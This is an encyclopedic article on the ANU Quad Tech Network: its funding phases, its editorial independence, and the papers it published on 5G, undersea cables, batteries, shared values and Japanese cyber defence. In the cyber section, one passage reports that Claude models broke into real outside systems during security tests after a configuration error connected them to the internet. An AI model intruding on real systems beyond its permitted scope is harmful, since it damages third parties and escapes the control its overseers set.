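# The Quad Tech Network of the ANU National Security College

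## What the Quad Tech Network was and how it was run

The Quad Tech Network (QTN) was an Australian programme of research and policy discussion about technology and security in the Indo-Pacific. The National Security College (NSC) at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra ran it from 2020, with Australian Government funding. Over three rounds of funding, the college commissioned papers from researchers in Australia, India, Japan and the United States, and in September 2023 it hosted a meeting of researchers and officials in Canberra. The papers covered mobile networks, supply chains, biotechnology, quantum computing, cyber security and artificial intelligence.

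### The Quad and its working terms

The Quad, short for Quadrilateral Security Dialogue, is a diplomatic grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. It began in 2007, lapsed after about a year and resumed in 2017, according to *The Quad Tech Network aims to ensure...* by the trade news outlet TelecomTV. The Stimson Center calls it an informal group in *An Evolving Agenda for the Quad*. The four leaders met by video in March 2021 and in person in Washington that September. MediaNama, an Indian technology news site, reported that they decided at the March meeting to form a Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group (CETWG), through which the governments coordinate on these technologies.

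Critical and emerging technologies are those that governments treat as important to security and prosperity. *Networked* (Rasser 2021), one of the network's first papers, gives artificial intelligence, quantum computing, biotechnology and 5G mobile networks as examples.

The QTN began as a Track 2 project and added a Track 1.5 meeting in its last phase. Track 1 is discussion between governments, and Track 2 is discussion among researchers and other non-officials. Vumetric's *‘Quad’ nations sign up for meta think-tank to advance ‘Techno-Democratic Statecraft’* (2021) describes Track 2 more bluntly, as work that think tanks and universities do in the hope that policymakers pay attention. Track 1.5 includes both officials and non-officials. The United States Studies Centre's *Meeting the moment* came out of one such meeting, attended by 35 officials, academics, industry people and policy researchers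 from the Quad countries.

### Why Australia set it up

By 2020 Australia's relations with China were very poor, at an all-time low according to TelecomTV. The pandemic had also made governments nervous about depending on distant suppliers. Concern about who builds telephone networks was older and more specific than either of these worries.

In August 2018 Australia became the first Quad country to bar what it called high-risk vendors from its 5G networks (Kuehn and Ray 2021, *This Connection Is Secure*). The government excluded any vendor "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", without naming the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE (Curtis and Rasser 2021, *A Techno-Diplomacy Strategy for Telecommunications in the Indo-Pacific*). The fear was that Beijing could use its 2017 National Intelligence Law to make a manufacturer hand over customers' data,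 or even shut a network down. In earlier mobile generations, an operator could keep a distrusted supplier out of the network's core and let it build the outer parts. Kuehn and Ray judged that this compromise was no longer effective, because 5G moves some core functions outward to be nearer the user. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, had looked for an alternative to a ban. According to Curtis and Rasser, it concluded that it could not fully remove the risk of a shutdown, even with full access to Huawei's source code and hardware designs and with all updates done inside Australia.

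The other three countries reached similar positions separately. Japan tightened its government procurement rules in December 2018, the United States issued an executive order in May 2019 and later excluded Huawei and ZTE by name, and India kept Chinese equipment out of its planned 5G trials in June 2020. Because the four governments had different rules for the same problem, there was an obvious case for funding their researchers to compare approaches.

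Cyber attacks were the other ongoing concern. Australia had recently updated its national cyber strategy, which Rasser saw as recognition that threats to the country's networks were changing rapidly. The Quad's foreign ministers also discussed "secure digital connectivity" in October 2020, as Ray, Jain and colleagues (2021) note in *The Digital Indo-Pacific*.

The immediate reason for the network was that the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) was writing Australia's first international strategy on cyber and critical technology, to replace a 2017 strategy that covered only cyber matters. In *Grant Award View*, the public notice of the grant, DFAT gave the network's purpose as supporting and complementing that work. It wanted policy-relevant research, better public understanding, and private access to the researchers' expertise. DFAT planned to release the strategy in late 2020,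 but it was still forthcoming when Rasser's paper appeared in early 2021. According to the Deccan Herald's *Australia announces cyber projects with India under AICCTP*, the foreign minister, Marise Payne, later launched the strategy and named the Quad among the groupings through which Australia would pursue its technology diplomacy.

### Funding and the three phases

The network was a small part of a larger programme of technology diplomacy. Its first grant was worth around A$500,000, MediaNama reported in December 2020. Payne, the Australian Foreign Minister, made the announcement on 23 December, near the end of the media release *Australia strengthens global discussion on cyber and critical technology* (2020). Most of the release was about the Sydney Dialogue, an annual technology summit for which the government was giving another institute A$1.5 million.

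DFAT paid the university to manage four research papers of 10,000 to 15,000 words each, arrange 12 private video calls between the department and the researchers, hold an online launch, and handle the contracts with the other institutions. The four founding partners were the NSC, the Observer Research Foundation in India, the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies in Japan and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in the United States. All four papers are dated February 2021, and the launch took place on 9 February.

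DFAT also funded Phase Two, which produced a second set of papers in late 2021. The Observer Research Foundation and CNAS each contributed one on telecommunications. *A Quad partnership to secure battery value chains* (Wilson 2021) came from outside the founding group. Policy Forum lists Jeffrey Wilson as research director of the Perth USAsia Centre.

The Department of Home Affairs funded Phase Three, in 2023, because it leads for Australia on the Quad's Working Group, according to the ANU National Security College. DFAT had wanted ideas for an Australian strategy, but the college now adjusted the network's objectives to support those of the Working Group, which brought the network closer to the Quad's official business. The programme also grew. The college held its Track 1.5 dialogue in September 2023, issued a long paper on biotechnology the same month, and published at least seventeen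 other papers. Those with a date on the college's site were written for the dialogue but went up between 28 November and 13 December 2023, two months or more after it. By then the contributing institutions also included Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Near East South Asia Center for Strategic Studies, Pacific Forum and two Japanese universities, Keio and Tokyo.

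No known government record gives the value of the Phase Two or Phase Three funding, so the cost of the whole programme is unknown. The first grant is a poor guide to the total, since Phase Three included an international meeting and several times as many papers.

| Phase | Dates | Funder | Institutions | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2020 to February 2021 | DFAT (around A$500,000) | NSC, Observer Research Foundation, National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies, CNAS | Four papers; online launch; 12 private calls planned |
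| Two | Late 2021 | DFAT (value not found) | The founding partners, with an author from the Perth USAsia Centre | Papers on 5G security, telecommunications diplomacy and batteries |
| Three | 2023 | Department of Home Affairs (value not found) | A wider group of universities and think tanks | Track 1.5 dialogue; biotechnology paper; at least seventeen other papers |

### How a paper came about

Papers started with a subject that suited the commission. The February 2021 series had four themes: national security, human rights and ethics, the region's connectivity and resilience, and peace and security between countries. The Australian National University's own share was fixed early. Its project record, *Quad Tech Network (QTN)*, describes a commission, running from July 2020 to June 2021, for a public report on human rights, ethics and technology to support the government's strategy. The record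 lists Lesley Seebeck and Adam Henschke as the investigators, but Ford and Clifford (2021), two legal scholars at the university, wrote the paper that the college published on that theme, *Embracing Difference*. The subject therefore seems to have stayed the same despite a change of personnel.

The college commissioned the work and the university subcontracted the partner institutions, whose researchers wrote the papers. Four staff members of the Observer Research Foundation wrote the Indian paper of Phase One. The college lists five authors for the Japanese paper: Kohei Takahashi, Tatsuo Ide, Ikuo Takahashi, Kazuo Tokito and Takahiro Sasaki.

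Katherine Mansted, the college's senior adviser for public policy, and Rory Medcalf, its head, edited the series in Phase One. In Phase Two, Medcalf edited it with William Stoltz, who held the same adviser's post as Mansted, and Jennifer Jackett, a doctoral candidate at the college. The editors' work went beyond correcting copy in at least one case. Rasser thanks Mansted and Medcalf, along with several others, for feedback, suggestions and "substantive contributions".

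The college then published each paper as a free download. The partners kept copyright in their work, according to the papers, and could publish it separately. CNAS released its edition of *Networked* (2021) on 19 January, three weeks before the Canberra launch, and the college acknowledges that edition as the first publication in its own version. The college also arranged public events for some papers. For example, Medcalf and Jackett recorded a conversation with Wilson about his battery paper.

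### What kind of body it was

Descriptions of the network differ on whose initiative it was. The papers of February and September 2021 carry a standard paragraph calling it "an Australian Government initiative", which the college managed with DFAT's support. *A strategy for Quad biotechnology collaboration* (van der Kley and Pavlich, 2023) calls it "an initiative of the NSC, delivered with support from the Australian Government". InnovationAus, an Australian technology news site, had already used the second description when it covered the battery paper in 2021.

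The college's current web page for *Networked* uses the newer label, calling the network an initiative of the NSC, but the paper attached to that page has the original wording. The page also says Rasser wrote the paper for the Quad Tech Network Dialogue, which took place two and a half years after the paper came out. The description looks like a standard paragraph pasted across the whole series, and it is not evidence of how the network started.

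The grant notice is the better guide to the first phase. Under it, the university was to manage the network "on behalf of DFAT". Legally, the QTN was a project under a grant from one government department to one university, which subcontracted some of the work. The notice does not mention a separate organisation with members or a constitution, and it lists no other government as a party. "Australian Government initiative" is therefore accurate for the start of the programme. The later label fits a college that had by then run the series for three years under two departments, although the government still paid for the series.

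The college states that the Quad Tech Network was not an official Quad initiative. The dates support this, since the network launched a month before the Quad's leaders agreed to create their Working Group. MediaNama wrongly reported in a December 2020 headline that Australia was setting up a body to coordinate between Quad countries on cyber affairs, and TelecomTV wrongly described the network as a new internal body of the Quad.

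The Quad Tech Network was a programme of four papers and a dozen video calls, and it had no means of carrying out the proposals in Rasser's paper. Its name made it easy to mistake for a body that could, and the paper probably added to the confusion. Rasser addressed several of his recommendations to "the Quad Tech Network" as though it could run joint research programmes and share computing resources among four countries. A Royal Australian Air Force summary page then listed his proposals, from securing supply chains to funding digital infrastructure across the region, as the network's own aims.

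### Government money and editorial independence

The Australian Government funded the network and had founded the college jointly with the university. In Phase One it was also a customer. DFAT wanted research on issues that reflected Australia's interests, held private calls with the researchers, and worked with the university on branding, media and the launch. Several of the people involved had government careers. Stoltz had worked in defence, intelligence and law enforcement, and Jackett was on leave from the Australian Government while she edited the series. Among the American authors, Rasser had been a CIA officer and Lisa Curtis had served on the White House's National Security Council staff until 2021. Such backgrounds are common in security policy institutes and give authors useful knowledge of how governments work. They also mean that the writers, editors and funders were likely to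 start from similar views of the world.

In the 2023 biotechnology paper, however, the college states that it is "independent in its activities, research and editorial judgment", that it takes no institutional positions, and that authors are solely responsible for their views. The grant notice is consistent with this. It gives the department a role in branding, publicity and the launch, but no power to approve or alter a paper's conclusions. The notice is only a summary, though, and the full agreement could contain more.

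The papers are better evidence, because they contain criticism of the governments concerned. Curtis and Rasser wrote that Australia had the least to offer of the four countries in 5G technology, and that India would have to change its protectionist policies. All four governments had settled on bans on suppliers, which Kuehn and Ray called a short-term fix that might harm innovation. A ministry checking drafts against its own policy would probably have softened some of this.

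The funding matters more for the choice of questions. DFAT commissioned work on how the Quad countries could cooperate on technology, and an author who accepted that commission had little reason to ask whether they should, or whether Australia would do better through some other grouping. Ford and Clifford came closest to asking either question when they argued that the four democracies differ considerably over how to govern technology, but they too were advising on how to make Quad diplomacy work. Readers can reasonably treat the papers as their authors' honest views on how to cooperate, but will need other sources for the case against cooperating.

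The independence statement also means that a proposal in a QTN paper is not Australian policy. This is easy to miss in the 2021 papers. Those by Rasser, by Ford and Clifford, by Ray and colleagues, by Kuehn and Ray, and by Curtis and Rasser share English-language front matter that describes a government initiative and has no disclaimer beside it.

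## The four papers of February 2021 on shared values, connectivity and cyber security

The four Phase One papers responded to DFAT's question about how the Quad countries could cooperate on technology. Two differ on whether shared democratic values are a sound basis for that cooperation. The other two, from India and Japan, deal more with what countries in the region can make, connect and defend.

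### Networked: a programme for democracies

Rasser asks what technology policy Australia should pursue through the Quad. He draws mainly on published policies and news reports, and his paper is more a programme for governments than a piece of research. He assumes that the countries leading in technologies such as AI and 5G will also set the rules for using them. He calls the contest over those rules between liberal democracies and authoritarian states "largely a binary one". As evidence, he notes that China had exported AI surveillance technology to more than 60 countries. He adds that the United States and Germany had also imported Chinese surveillance technology, so the buyers were not all authoritarian states.

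His answer is "techno-democratic statecraft", an approach to policy with seven qualities:

- **Proactive:** each country sets priorities from its own needs and does not simply chase a competitor.
- **All inclusive:** governments treat research money, skills and education as connected.
- **Whole of society:** the state supports basic research and steps in where companies' plans and public needs diverge.
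- **Flexible:** support for industry goes together with protective measures such as export controls.
- **Values driven:** decisions respect human rights and political freedoms.
- **Multilateral:** countries pool knowledge that none of them has alone.
- **Pragmatic:** democracies work with other states where interests meet, for example with China and Russia on climate change.

Values and pragmatism can conflict. Rasser's only rule for such cases is that problems crossing borders should come before "ideological rigidity".

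To show how far apart the four countries stood, he compared their handling of facial recognition and personal data in 2020.

| Country | Facial recognition | Data rules |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A parliamentary committee rejected a bill for a national database in 2019, but states kept uploading licence photographs to a shared one | Robust privacy law; critics thought the regulator overburdened and underfunded |
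| India | The government planned a nationwide matching system; authorities used the technology during protests in 2019 and 2020 | A draft law with broad exceptions for law enforcement |
| Japan | Companies used it widely, including for payments and for monitoring staff | A dedicated commission since 2016, with a mandate to cooperate internationally |
| United States | No national law; several cities and states banned police use | No coherent national framework; companies mostly wrote their own policies |

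The table condenses short sketches that record different kinds of facts for each country. The sketches show that the four countries differed, but they cannot be used to rank them. Rasser identifies India as an outlier because its government often shut down internet access to suppress protests.

Four of his eight recommendations would have Australia lead the Quad. Australia would promote norms for cyberspace and shared monitoring of attacks, bring the United States into a supply chain initiative with Japan and India, develop 5G and its successors, and set up a standing fund for digital infrastructure in emerging countries. The other four would build Australia's capacity through joint research and testing, easier movement of scientists, shared computing power and data, and prize competitions.

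The computing proposal is the most directly about AI. Training machine learning systems takes large datasets and a great deal of computing power. Rasser cited an OpenAI estimate that the computing used in leading AI research grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Few researchers had access to resources on that scale, so he proposed a Quad research cloud, modelled on a planned American scheme for academics. Researchers in all four countries would share computing resources and pooled datasets in a standard format. For sensitive data, he pointed to fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted, so a model could learn from records without revealing their contents.

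He gave no cost for the research cloud and did not settle who would run it or whose privacy law would apply. His comparison suggests that the privacy question would have been hard. As a starting point for answering it, he offered a framework for trusted data flows that Japan had submitted to the World Economic Forum in May 2020.

A scheme like this needs public money and an agreement among four states. Rasser also proposed free movement for scientists, which he likened to Europe's Schengen area and which would require new visa rules. Joint defence research would require exemptions from American arms export controls and, on his account, an end to India's defence ties with Russia. Only governments could carry out these schemes, although he assigned several of them to the network.

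### Embracing Difference: what agreed words can hide

Ford and Clifford asked what human rights and ethics could contribute to the Quad's dealings over technology. They used legal and conceptual argument, with privacy law as a case study. Their main worry was that broad principles would become "fig leaves", with governments agreeing on a word without resolving their differences over its meaning. For instance, two governments could endorse "fairness" in automated welfare decisions while one meant treating every applicant identically and the other meant giving disadvantaged groups extra help.

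They observe that the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, look much like a set published in Beijing that year. If both sides of Rasser's contest can sign similar principles, the principles are little help in identifying what divides them.

Ford and Clifford also hold that technologies carry the values of the societies that make them, partly through the data used to train them. Some of their support is weak. They suggest that films such as *The Terminator* taught Americans to distrust robots while cartoons made the Japanese fond of them, but only as something media scholars might argue. They also acknowledge that little research existed on whether people in different Asian countries would accept AI-assisted government decisions, so their case that societies differ is stronger than any estimate of how much.

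Even if the four governments agreed on meanings, much of the rule-making would remain in private hands. Technology companies design the systems, help to write industry standards and influence what the public and politicians think regulation can do. Ford and Clifford compare this with marine safety, where London cargo insurers developed rules centuries ago that states later adopted as law. Governments that work closely with the companies risk letting them steer policy.

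Ford and Clifford also cite company influence as one reason why ethics had done better than human rights law as a framework for AI. Ethical principles are usually voluntary, and large technology companies prefer them to legal duties. The language of human rights had also lost some of its appeal, which Ford and Clifford link to a backlash against globalisation and to the perceived hypocrisy of Western governments after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They write that talk of human rights could make officials defensive even inside Australian departments. They do not conclude that ethics is the better framework, because a voluntary code gives an injured person no legal remedy.

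They held this view in early 2021 and made an exception for the European Union, where rights had more weight. The EU has since gone much further with binding law. Since August 2026 its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

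The privacy case study shows how national law can obstruct cooperation between friendly countries. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, restricts transfers of personal data to countries without equivalent protection. The four Quad members stood in four different positions towards it:

- **Japan** obtained a European decision in 2019 that allowed data to flow freely.
- **India** was debating a bill that largely followed the European model.
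- **The United States** had lost two successive transfer arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, when the EU's highest court struck them down.
- **Australia** had no such arrangement, and its law recognised no general right to privacy.

In the 2020 case, the judges were particularly concerned about police and intelligence agencies' access to data. Ford and Clifford infer that Australia might fail the European test even if it reformed its commercial privacy law, because of its surveillance powers and its membership of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. A country in that position would have to weigh easier data transfers against its security practices. The case study is better evidence of friction with Europe than within the Quad, about which Ford and Clifford give little detail beyond Australia's own limits on sending data abroad.

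Their recommendations concern process more than the content of rules. They say DFAT should bring Australian agencies together before seeking agreement abroad. The Quad should involve companies, universities and civil society, help poorer countries take part in debates about regulation, and work on standards for particular uses of AI instead of more general principles. In regional diplomacy they would emphasise prosperity and safety and say less about human rights, while arguing for those rights at the United Nations. This might make governments in the region more willing to listen. But they report that Beijing was trying to shift the UN's human rights work towards economic development, and they do not fully confront the risk that a Quad that talked mainly about prosperity could reinforce that shift.

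### The Digital Indo-Pacific: a comparison of seven countries

Ray and colleagues started from the region's resilience, which they define as its ability to withstand and recover from shocks caused by major partners' actions. They compared India, Australia, Singapore, Vietnam, Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia, using published statistics and policy documents. Only India and Australia belong to the Quad, so the paper studies the region where the Quad hoped to work rather than the Quad itself.

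The comparison has four layers. The first covers minerals and manufacturing. The second covers the digital economy and includes an estimate that Chinese investors had put about US$4 billion into Indian technology since 2014, compared with roughly $30 billion from American investors and nearly $12 billion from Japanese investors. The third covers who can take part. About half of India's population was online, and only 60.6 per cent of Cambodia's had electricity. The fourth covers regulation. Vietnam, for example, required companies to keep virtually all its citizens' personal data inside the country, while Australia required this for some health records.

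Rare earths show how the method works. They are a group of 17 elements used in products such as phones, screens and electric cars. Ray and colleagues chart US Geological Survey figures for 2019:

| Country | Share of world mine production | Share of world reserves |
|---|---|---|
| China | 63% | 37% |
| United States | 12% | 1% |
| Australia | 10% | 1% |
| India | 2% | 6% |
| Vietnam | Not listed separately | 18% |
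| Rest of the world | 13% | 37% |

China's share of rare earth mining was much larger than its share of the deposits. Australia and the United States produced far more than their reserves would suggest, and India produced less, so geology alone does not explain who supplies the market. Price also appears to matter. India stopped mining rare earths in 2004 because Chinese imports were cheaper, and resumed in 2011, with a Japanese partner, after China restricted its exports. Processing typically uses concentrated acids and often leaves slightly radioactive waste, so a new producer has to pay for safeguards or accept environmental damage.

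The figures can identify a dependence and suggest where other supplies might come from, but not how soon a mine in Vietnam could open or at what price it could compete. The table may also understate the dependence on China because it covers mine production, and a country that mines its own ore can still rely on another to separate the elements. Ray and colleagues call Australia the second-largest producer in 2019, although the United States ranks ahead of it in their own chart.

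Their ten recommendations follow the four layers. They propose research partnerships on rare earths and on semiconductors, common standards for digital payments, wider use of digital identity systems, and links between start-up hubs. They also call for investment in basic infrastructure and skills, regular Track 1.5 talks on data governance, and study of public digital systems that already work, such as India's.

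The tenth is a "Chrome Dot Network", through which the Quad would certify people, organisations and countries that met baseline standards for technology products and services. The model was the Blue Dot Network, a certification scheme for infrastructure projects. Ford and Clifford's objection is fairly strong here, because the Quad would have to agree on the baseline before it could certify anyone.

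### Building Cooperation: Japan's view of cyber security

The Japanese paper, *Building Cooperation* (Takahashi, Ide and colleagues, 2021), is a set of separately written essays on defence technology, law and cyber conflict. The contributors discuss what Japan could offer the Quad and what held it back. They included a serving naval officer, a lawyer, and two retired senior officers with posts at Fujitsu and Hitachi. They had practical knowledge of Japan's defences, and some had a professional interest in strengthening them.

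Ide compared two official views of the technologies that would matter most in future defence. NATO's list, published in 2020, named data, artificial intelligence, autonomy, space, hypersonics, quantum technology, biotechnology and materials. In 2019, Japan's defence ministry had listed the electromagnetic spectrum, persistent surveillance (including from space), cyber defence, underwater warfare, and weapons that strike from beyond an enemy's range. Autonomy, space and hypersonic flight appear in both documents, and Ide thought joint research was possible in those areas.

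NATO listed technologies and considered what they might do, while Japan listed military tasks and considered what they required, so the absence of AI from Japan's headings does not mean that Japan ignored it. Ide thought NATO's method was better for finding unexpected breakthroughs. In the paper's conclusion, Kohei Takahashi questioned the value of such lists altogether, because they reward invention and leave out the harder work of getting a technology into use.

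Japanese law limited what the country could do in a cyber conflict. Article 9 of the constitution renounces war. Ikuo Takahashi writes that the government interpreted it as allowing Japan to use force against the source of an attack but not to extend its response beyond Japanese territory, so it was unclear whether Japan could lawfully counterattack a foreign computer. The police could physically restrain someone about to commit a crime, but their powers did not clearly cover disabling a system. Japan also lacked an adequate security clearance system for private companies, which made it harder for allies to share secrets with them.

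A state can deter an attack by making it likely to fail (denial) or by threatening to retaliate (punishment). Tokito explains why both are difficult in cyberspace. Defenders cannot remove every weakness from their software, and attackers can easily obtain advanced tools on the black market. Punishment requires knowing whom to punish, and attackers can hide or imitate someone else. Punishment has sometimes been possible. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the United States identified North Korea as the source and imposed financial sanctions. American planners had also added resilience, the ability to keep working and recover quickly, as a third form of deterrence. Attacks still kept increasing, and Tokito doubted that deterrence was working well.

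Sasaki expected AI to help both defenders and attackers. Defenders would use it to watch network traffic, recognise unfamiliar malicious software by its behaviour and respond faster. Attackers would use it to choose targets, write deceptive emails and spread disinformation. AI systems would also become targets, because false data can mislead them. He foresaw AI fighting AI without human intervention, and thought China would value it more for attack than for defence. He cited a single Japanese article from 2019 for nearly all of this technical forecast. His claim that insider attacks by Chinese employees were frequent in Japan was less well supported, since none of the cases he listed was clearly such an attack.

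The general forecast about automation has held up, and events have gone beyond his examples. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the American AI company Anthropic described how its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

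Sasaki proposed that the Quad countries share intelligence on cyber threats, check disinformation together, study the use of AI, hold joint exercises and exchange people for training. He accepted that two or three countries might have to begin without the rest. Kohei Takahashi advised the network to establish what it could do, what Australia wanted from it, what each member could contribute, and which interests and principles the members shared. That one of the founding partners raised such basic questions in a launch paper suggests that the network's purpose was still unsettled.

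### How far Rasser and Ford and Clifford disagree

Ford and Clifford reply directly to Rasser that cooperation need not be based on promoting democracy or on "techno-democratic statecraft", because the Quad can find common ground with Indo-Pacific countries that are not electoral democracies.

Rasser had already conceded much of this, accepting that each camp has internal differences and that both want AI systems to be safe. He calls full alignment within the Quad "unreasonable and unrealistic", and also undesirable, because democracies gain from being able to try different approaches. He also supports working with Singapore and Vietnam. Ford and Clifford want diplomacy to promote openness, the rule of law and human rights. Neither paper calls for one set of rules across the four countries or treats democracy as irrelevant.

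The papers differ on where to begin. Rasser wants the Quad to settle a common position and then bring in others. Ford and Clifford would first ask South-East Asian countries what they want, and they criticise the habit of forming "our vision" and then selling it abroad as quasi-colonial. The other two papers give Ford and Clifford some support. Ray and colleagues describe the region's reluctance to choose between Washington and Beijing, and Takahashi and colleagues warn against letting the Quad look like an anti-China clique.

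They also differ on how much the shared values settle. Rasser thinks democracies vary around a common core, while Ford and Clifford doubt that the core has a fixed meaning. Rasser's comparison partly answers this doubt, because some of the differences that matter are institutional, not cultural. An Australian parliamentary committee could stop a surveillance bill, and the Indian press could reveal the use of facial recognition at protests. Indians also criticised that use, so treating the government's practice as an expression of Indian values would be a mistake. Ford and Clifford recognise that societies disagree internally, but they give no test for telling a legitimate difference from an abuse.

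Rasser needs such a test even more. He wants the Quad to cut off technology exports that enable illiberal uses, and to impose joint sanctions on the organisations and individuals responsible for them. The four governments would first have to agree on what counts as a violation. He does not say whether India's internet shutdowns would qualify, and India would have a vote. The research cloud and the Chrome Dot certificate also require this kind of agreement, though to a lesser degree than sanctions. Sharing warnings about cyber attacks and studying rare earth processing do not require it.

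## The proposals for particular technologies, 2021 to 2023

The papers of February 2021 dealt mostly with how four democracies might cooperate on technology in general. From August 2021 most authors focused on a single technology and considered what the governments should build, fund or regulate together. Phase Two covered batteries, 5G, undersea cables and biotechnology. The 2023 papers returned to these subjects and added energy, digital trade, quantum computing and the scientific workforce. Narrower questions made the proposals easier to check. They also exposed competition among the four countries' industries, a problem the general papers had discussed less.

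### 5G networks

A ban on Huawei and ZTE removes two suppliers but leaves other ways for a network to fail. Kuehn and Ray sorted these risks into three types. Technical risk comes from the design of 5G, which connects so many devices that malicious software could flood a network with signals and bring it down. Supply chain risk comes from the hundreds of vendors and subcontractors behind each piece of equipment. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, more than 18,000 customers downloaded a malicious update from a supplier they trusted. Capability risk comes from a shortage of people and institutions able to monitor networks. Companies and universities can now run private 5G networks, often without a large operator's experience.

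Kuehn and Ray wanted governments to judge vendors by their conduct, under transparent international standards. The Quad countries would assess supply chains jointly, define trustworthy behaviour for vendors and coordinate their positions in standards bodies. They would also form a "5G Resilience Alliance" with industry, which could set up regional centres to inspect code and test equipment. A vendor could then certify a product once for all four markets. At the time, each country had its own rules. India, for instance, let carriers use only "trusted products" from "trusted sources", and reportedly explained the criteria at a meeting that excluded Huawei and ZTE.

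Inspection works best against flaws already in the equipment. It would do less to prevent a shutdown ordered later from Beijing, which was the risk behind Australia's ban. Because a common test would catch careless vendors more reliably than vendors coerced by their government, the four governments would probably still exclude some companies based on where they are located.

Curtis and Rasser asked what a country should buy once it has excluded Huawei. Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung sell proven equipment, but their products generally do not work together, so an operator that picks one is tied to it for about ten years. Curtis and Rasser preferred Open RAN, a mobile network design that lets radio equipment from different makers work together. It replaces much of the specialised hardware with software, which makes it easier for new companies to enter the market. Their best example was the Japanese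 operator Rakuten, whose Open RAN network was on track to reach over 90 per cent of Japan's population by mid-2021. They accepted that the savings were uncertain, that the industry had yet to agree on security measures, and that performance in crowded cities needed to improve.

Curtis and Rasser thought Open RAN would be safer because open interfaces would make its software easier to check than sealed equipment. Kuehn and Ray warned that a patchwork of components and interfaces could be more vulnerable than existing designs. They could both be right, because easier checking helps only operators with the skill to do it, which many smaller operators lack.

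Price is another difficulty. In *Taking a strategic view of telecom networks in Indo-Pacific*, Patil (2023) writes that developing countries with tight budgets are turning to cheaper Chinese equipment. He puts Huawei's share of global 5G revenue at 29 per cent and ZTE's at 11 per cent. Curtis and Rasser wanted the Quad to subsidise alternatives and to support any country that Beijing punished for refusing Chinese technology. They cited a US$500 million American loan for a mobile network in Ethiopia as a model, but did not estimate how much the Indo-Pacific would need.

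### Undersea cables and Southeast Asian scepticism

Undersea cables carry about 95 per cent of data between continents. Curtis and Rasser feared that Chinese involvement in building them would make espionage or sabotage easier. The Quad started from a stronger position in cables than in 5G. America's SubCom, Japan's NEC and France's Alcatel Submarine Networks together held more than 90 per cent of the market, although Huawei Marine, by then under another Chinese owner, had built or repaired nearly 100 of the world's roughly 400 cables.

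Curtis and Rasser proposed that the four governments jointly finance new cables, as Australia, Japan and the United States had done for Palau in 2020. They also wanted joint monitoring of Chinese survey ships in the Indian Ocean, and stronger international law, since no treaty covered cyber attacks on cables. But they also wrote that fishing near coastlines causes most cable breaks, so monitoring Chinese ships would address a less common danger.

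Excluding a low bidder can also raise the price of a cable or stall the project. In June 2021 Huawei Marine bid over 20 per cent below its rivals for a Pacific islands cable that had already drawn American security warnings, and the World Bank-led consortium did not award the contract. Private investors face a similar problem, because a cable can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and operate for 25 years. Some critics also feared that separating Chinese companies from the network would split the internet. Curtis and Rasser left these objections to a future dialogue between governments and industry.

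Manantan (2023), in *The ASEAN-Quad partnership in undersea cables*, reported that people in Southeast Asia still saw the Quad as an exclusive club, much like AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. They worried that such groupings would divide the region into rival camps. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had avoided the language of democracy against autocracy, although the Quad's support for sovereignty and the peaceful settlement of disputes appealed to it.

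Manantan cited no polling for this, but it fits the reluctance to choose sides that Ray and colleagues described in Phase One. It also weakens the case for the first item in Curtis and Rasser's strategy, a campaign to tell people in the region about the risks of technology from autocracies.

Manantan proposed that the Quad earn trust through practical help with cables. A Track 1.5 working group would clarify how international law protects cables, extend an existing list of cyber contacts to cable incidents, and rehearse crises. A separate forum would bring governments, companies and civil society together on tenders and training. He also wanted environmental assessments to guide route choices.

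Manantan's plan does less to address two problems he identified. Contractors were already routing cables around the South China Sea, largely because of Beijing's slow approvals, and a working group without China could not speed up those approvals. Companies in the Quad countries also put profit before security. SubCom and NEC compete for the same contracts, while Meta, Google and Microsoft are often interested in partnering with Chinese state operators. Manantan suggested consultation and incentives but did not specify the incentives. ASEAN created its own cable working group in 2024, according to Fulcrum's *Enhancing ASEAN-EU Cooperation on Subsea Cable Security*, but still has no joint system for responding to incidents. The Quad might now do better to support that group than to start another.

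The ANU National Security College's *Telecommunications in the Pacific Islands region*, by Amanda Watson and Ioana Chan Mow, similarly advised Quad countries to work directly with local communications ministries where possible, so that the money went to each Pacific country's own priorities.

### Batteries and critical minerals

Wilson's 2021 battery paper traced the stages between a mine and an electric car. Brookes wrote in *Australia urged to think strategically on battery value chains* that Australia and Chile supplied almost all the raw materials. China dominated the next stages, refining and the manufacture of active materials (the chemicals in a battery that store and release energy), and had about half of the market for finished cells. A country with plenty of lithium could still depend on China to make it usable. Wilson called these stages choke points, which an accident could interrupt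 or a government could close during a dispute.

He proposed a Quad battery partnership, perhaps under a joint memorandum of understanding, in which each country would specialise. Australia would move from mining into processing, India would manufacture, and Japan and the United States would provide capital, technology and customers.

Two years later Wilson found little progress on the idea. In *Coordinating the Quad on critical minerals* (2023), he reported that all four countries were active in the supply chain from lithium to electric vehicles, but that they had no major trade or investment links with one another in it and each had closer ties to China. For minerals in general, he named rare earths as the exception, since Japan had backed the Australian miner Lynas after China cut off supplies in 2010.

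Wilson blamed economic nationalism. The US Inflation Reduction Act offered about US$300 billion in clean energy subsidies, with conditions that favoured American production. India protected its manufacturers with high tariffs, Japan's car industry kept its limited electric vehicle capacity at home, and Australian ministers wanted to manufacture what the country mined. All four pursued the profitable final products and neglected the processing stage, where China was most dominant.

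Wilson proposed a bargain over which country would do what. The United States would extend its subsidies to products from friendly countries, Japan would share technology, and India would open its market in return for some of that technology. Australia would have to be realistic about how much processing it could do profitably, a more cautious position than he had taken in 2021. His diagnosis is convincing because it explains why governments with the same stated aim had built so little together. His remedy is less convincing because it requires each government to give up something its own voters or industries want, and Wilson conceded that the Quad was not designed for such bargains.

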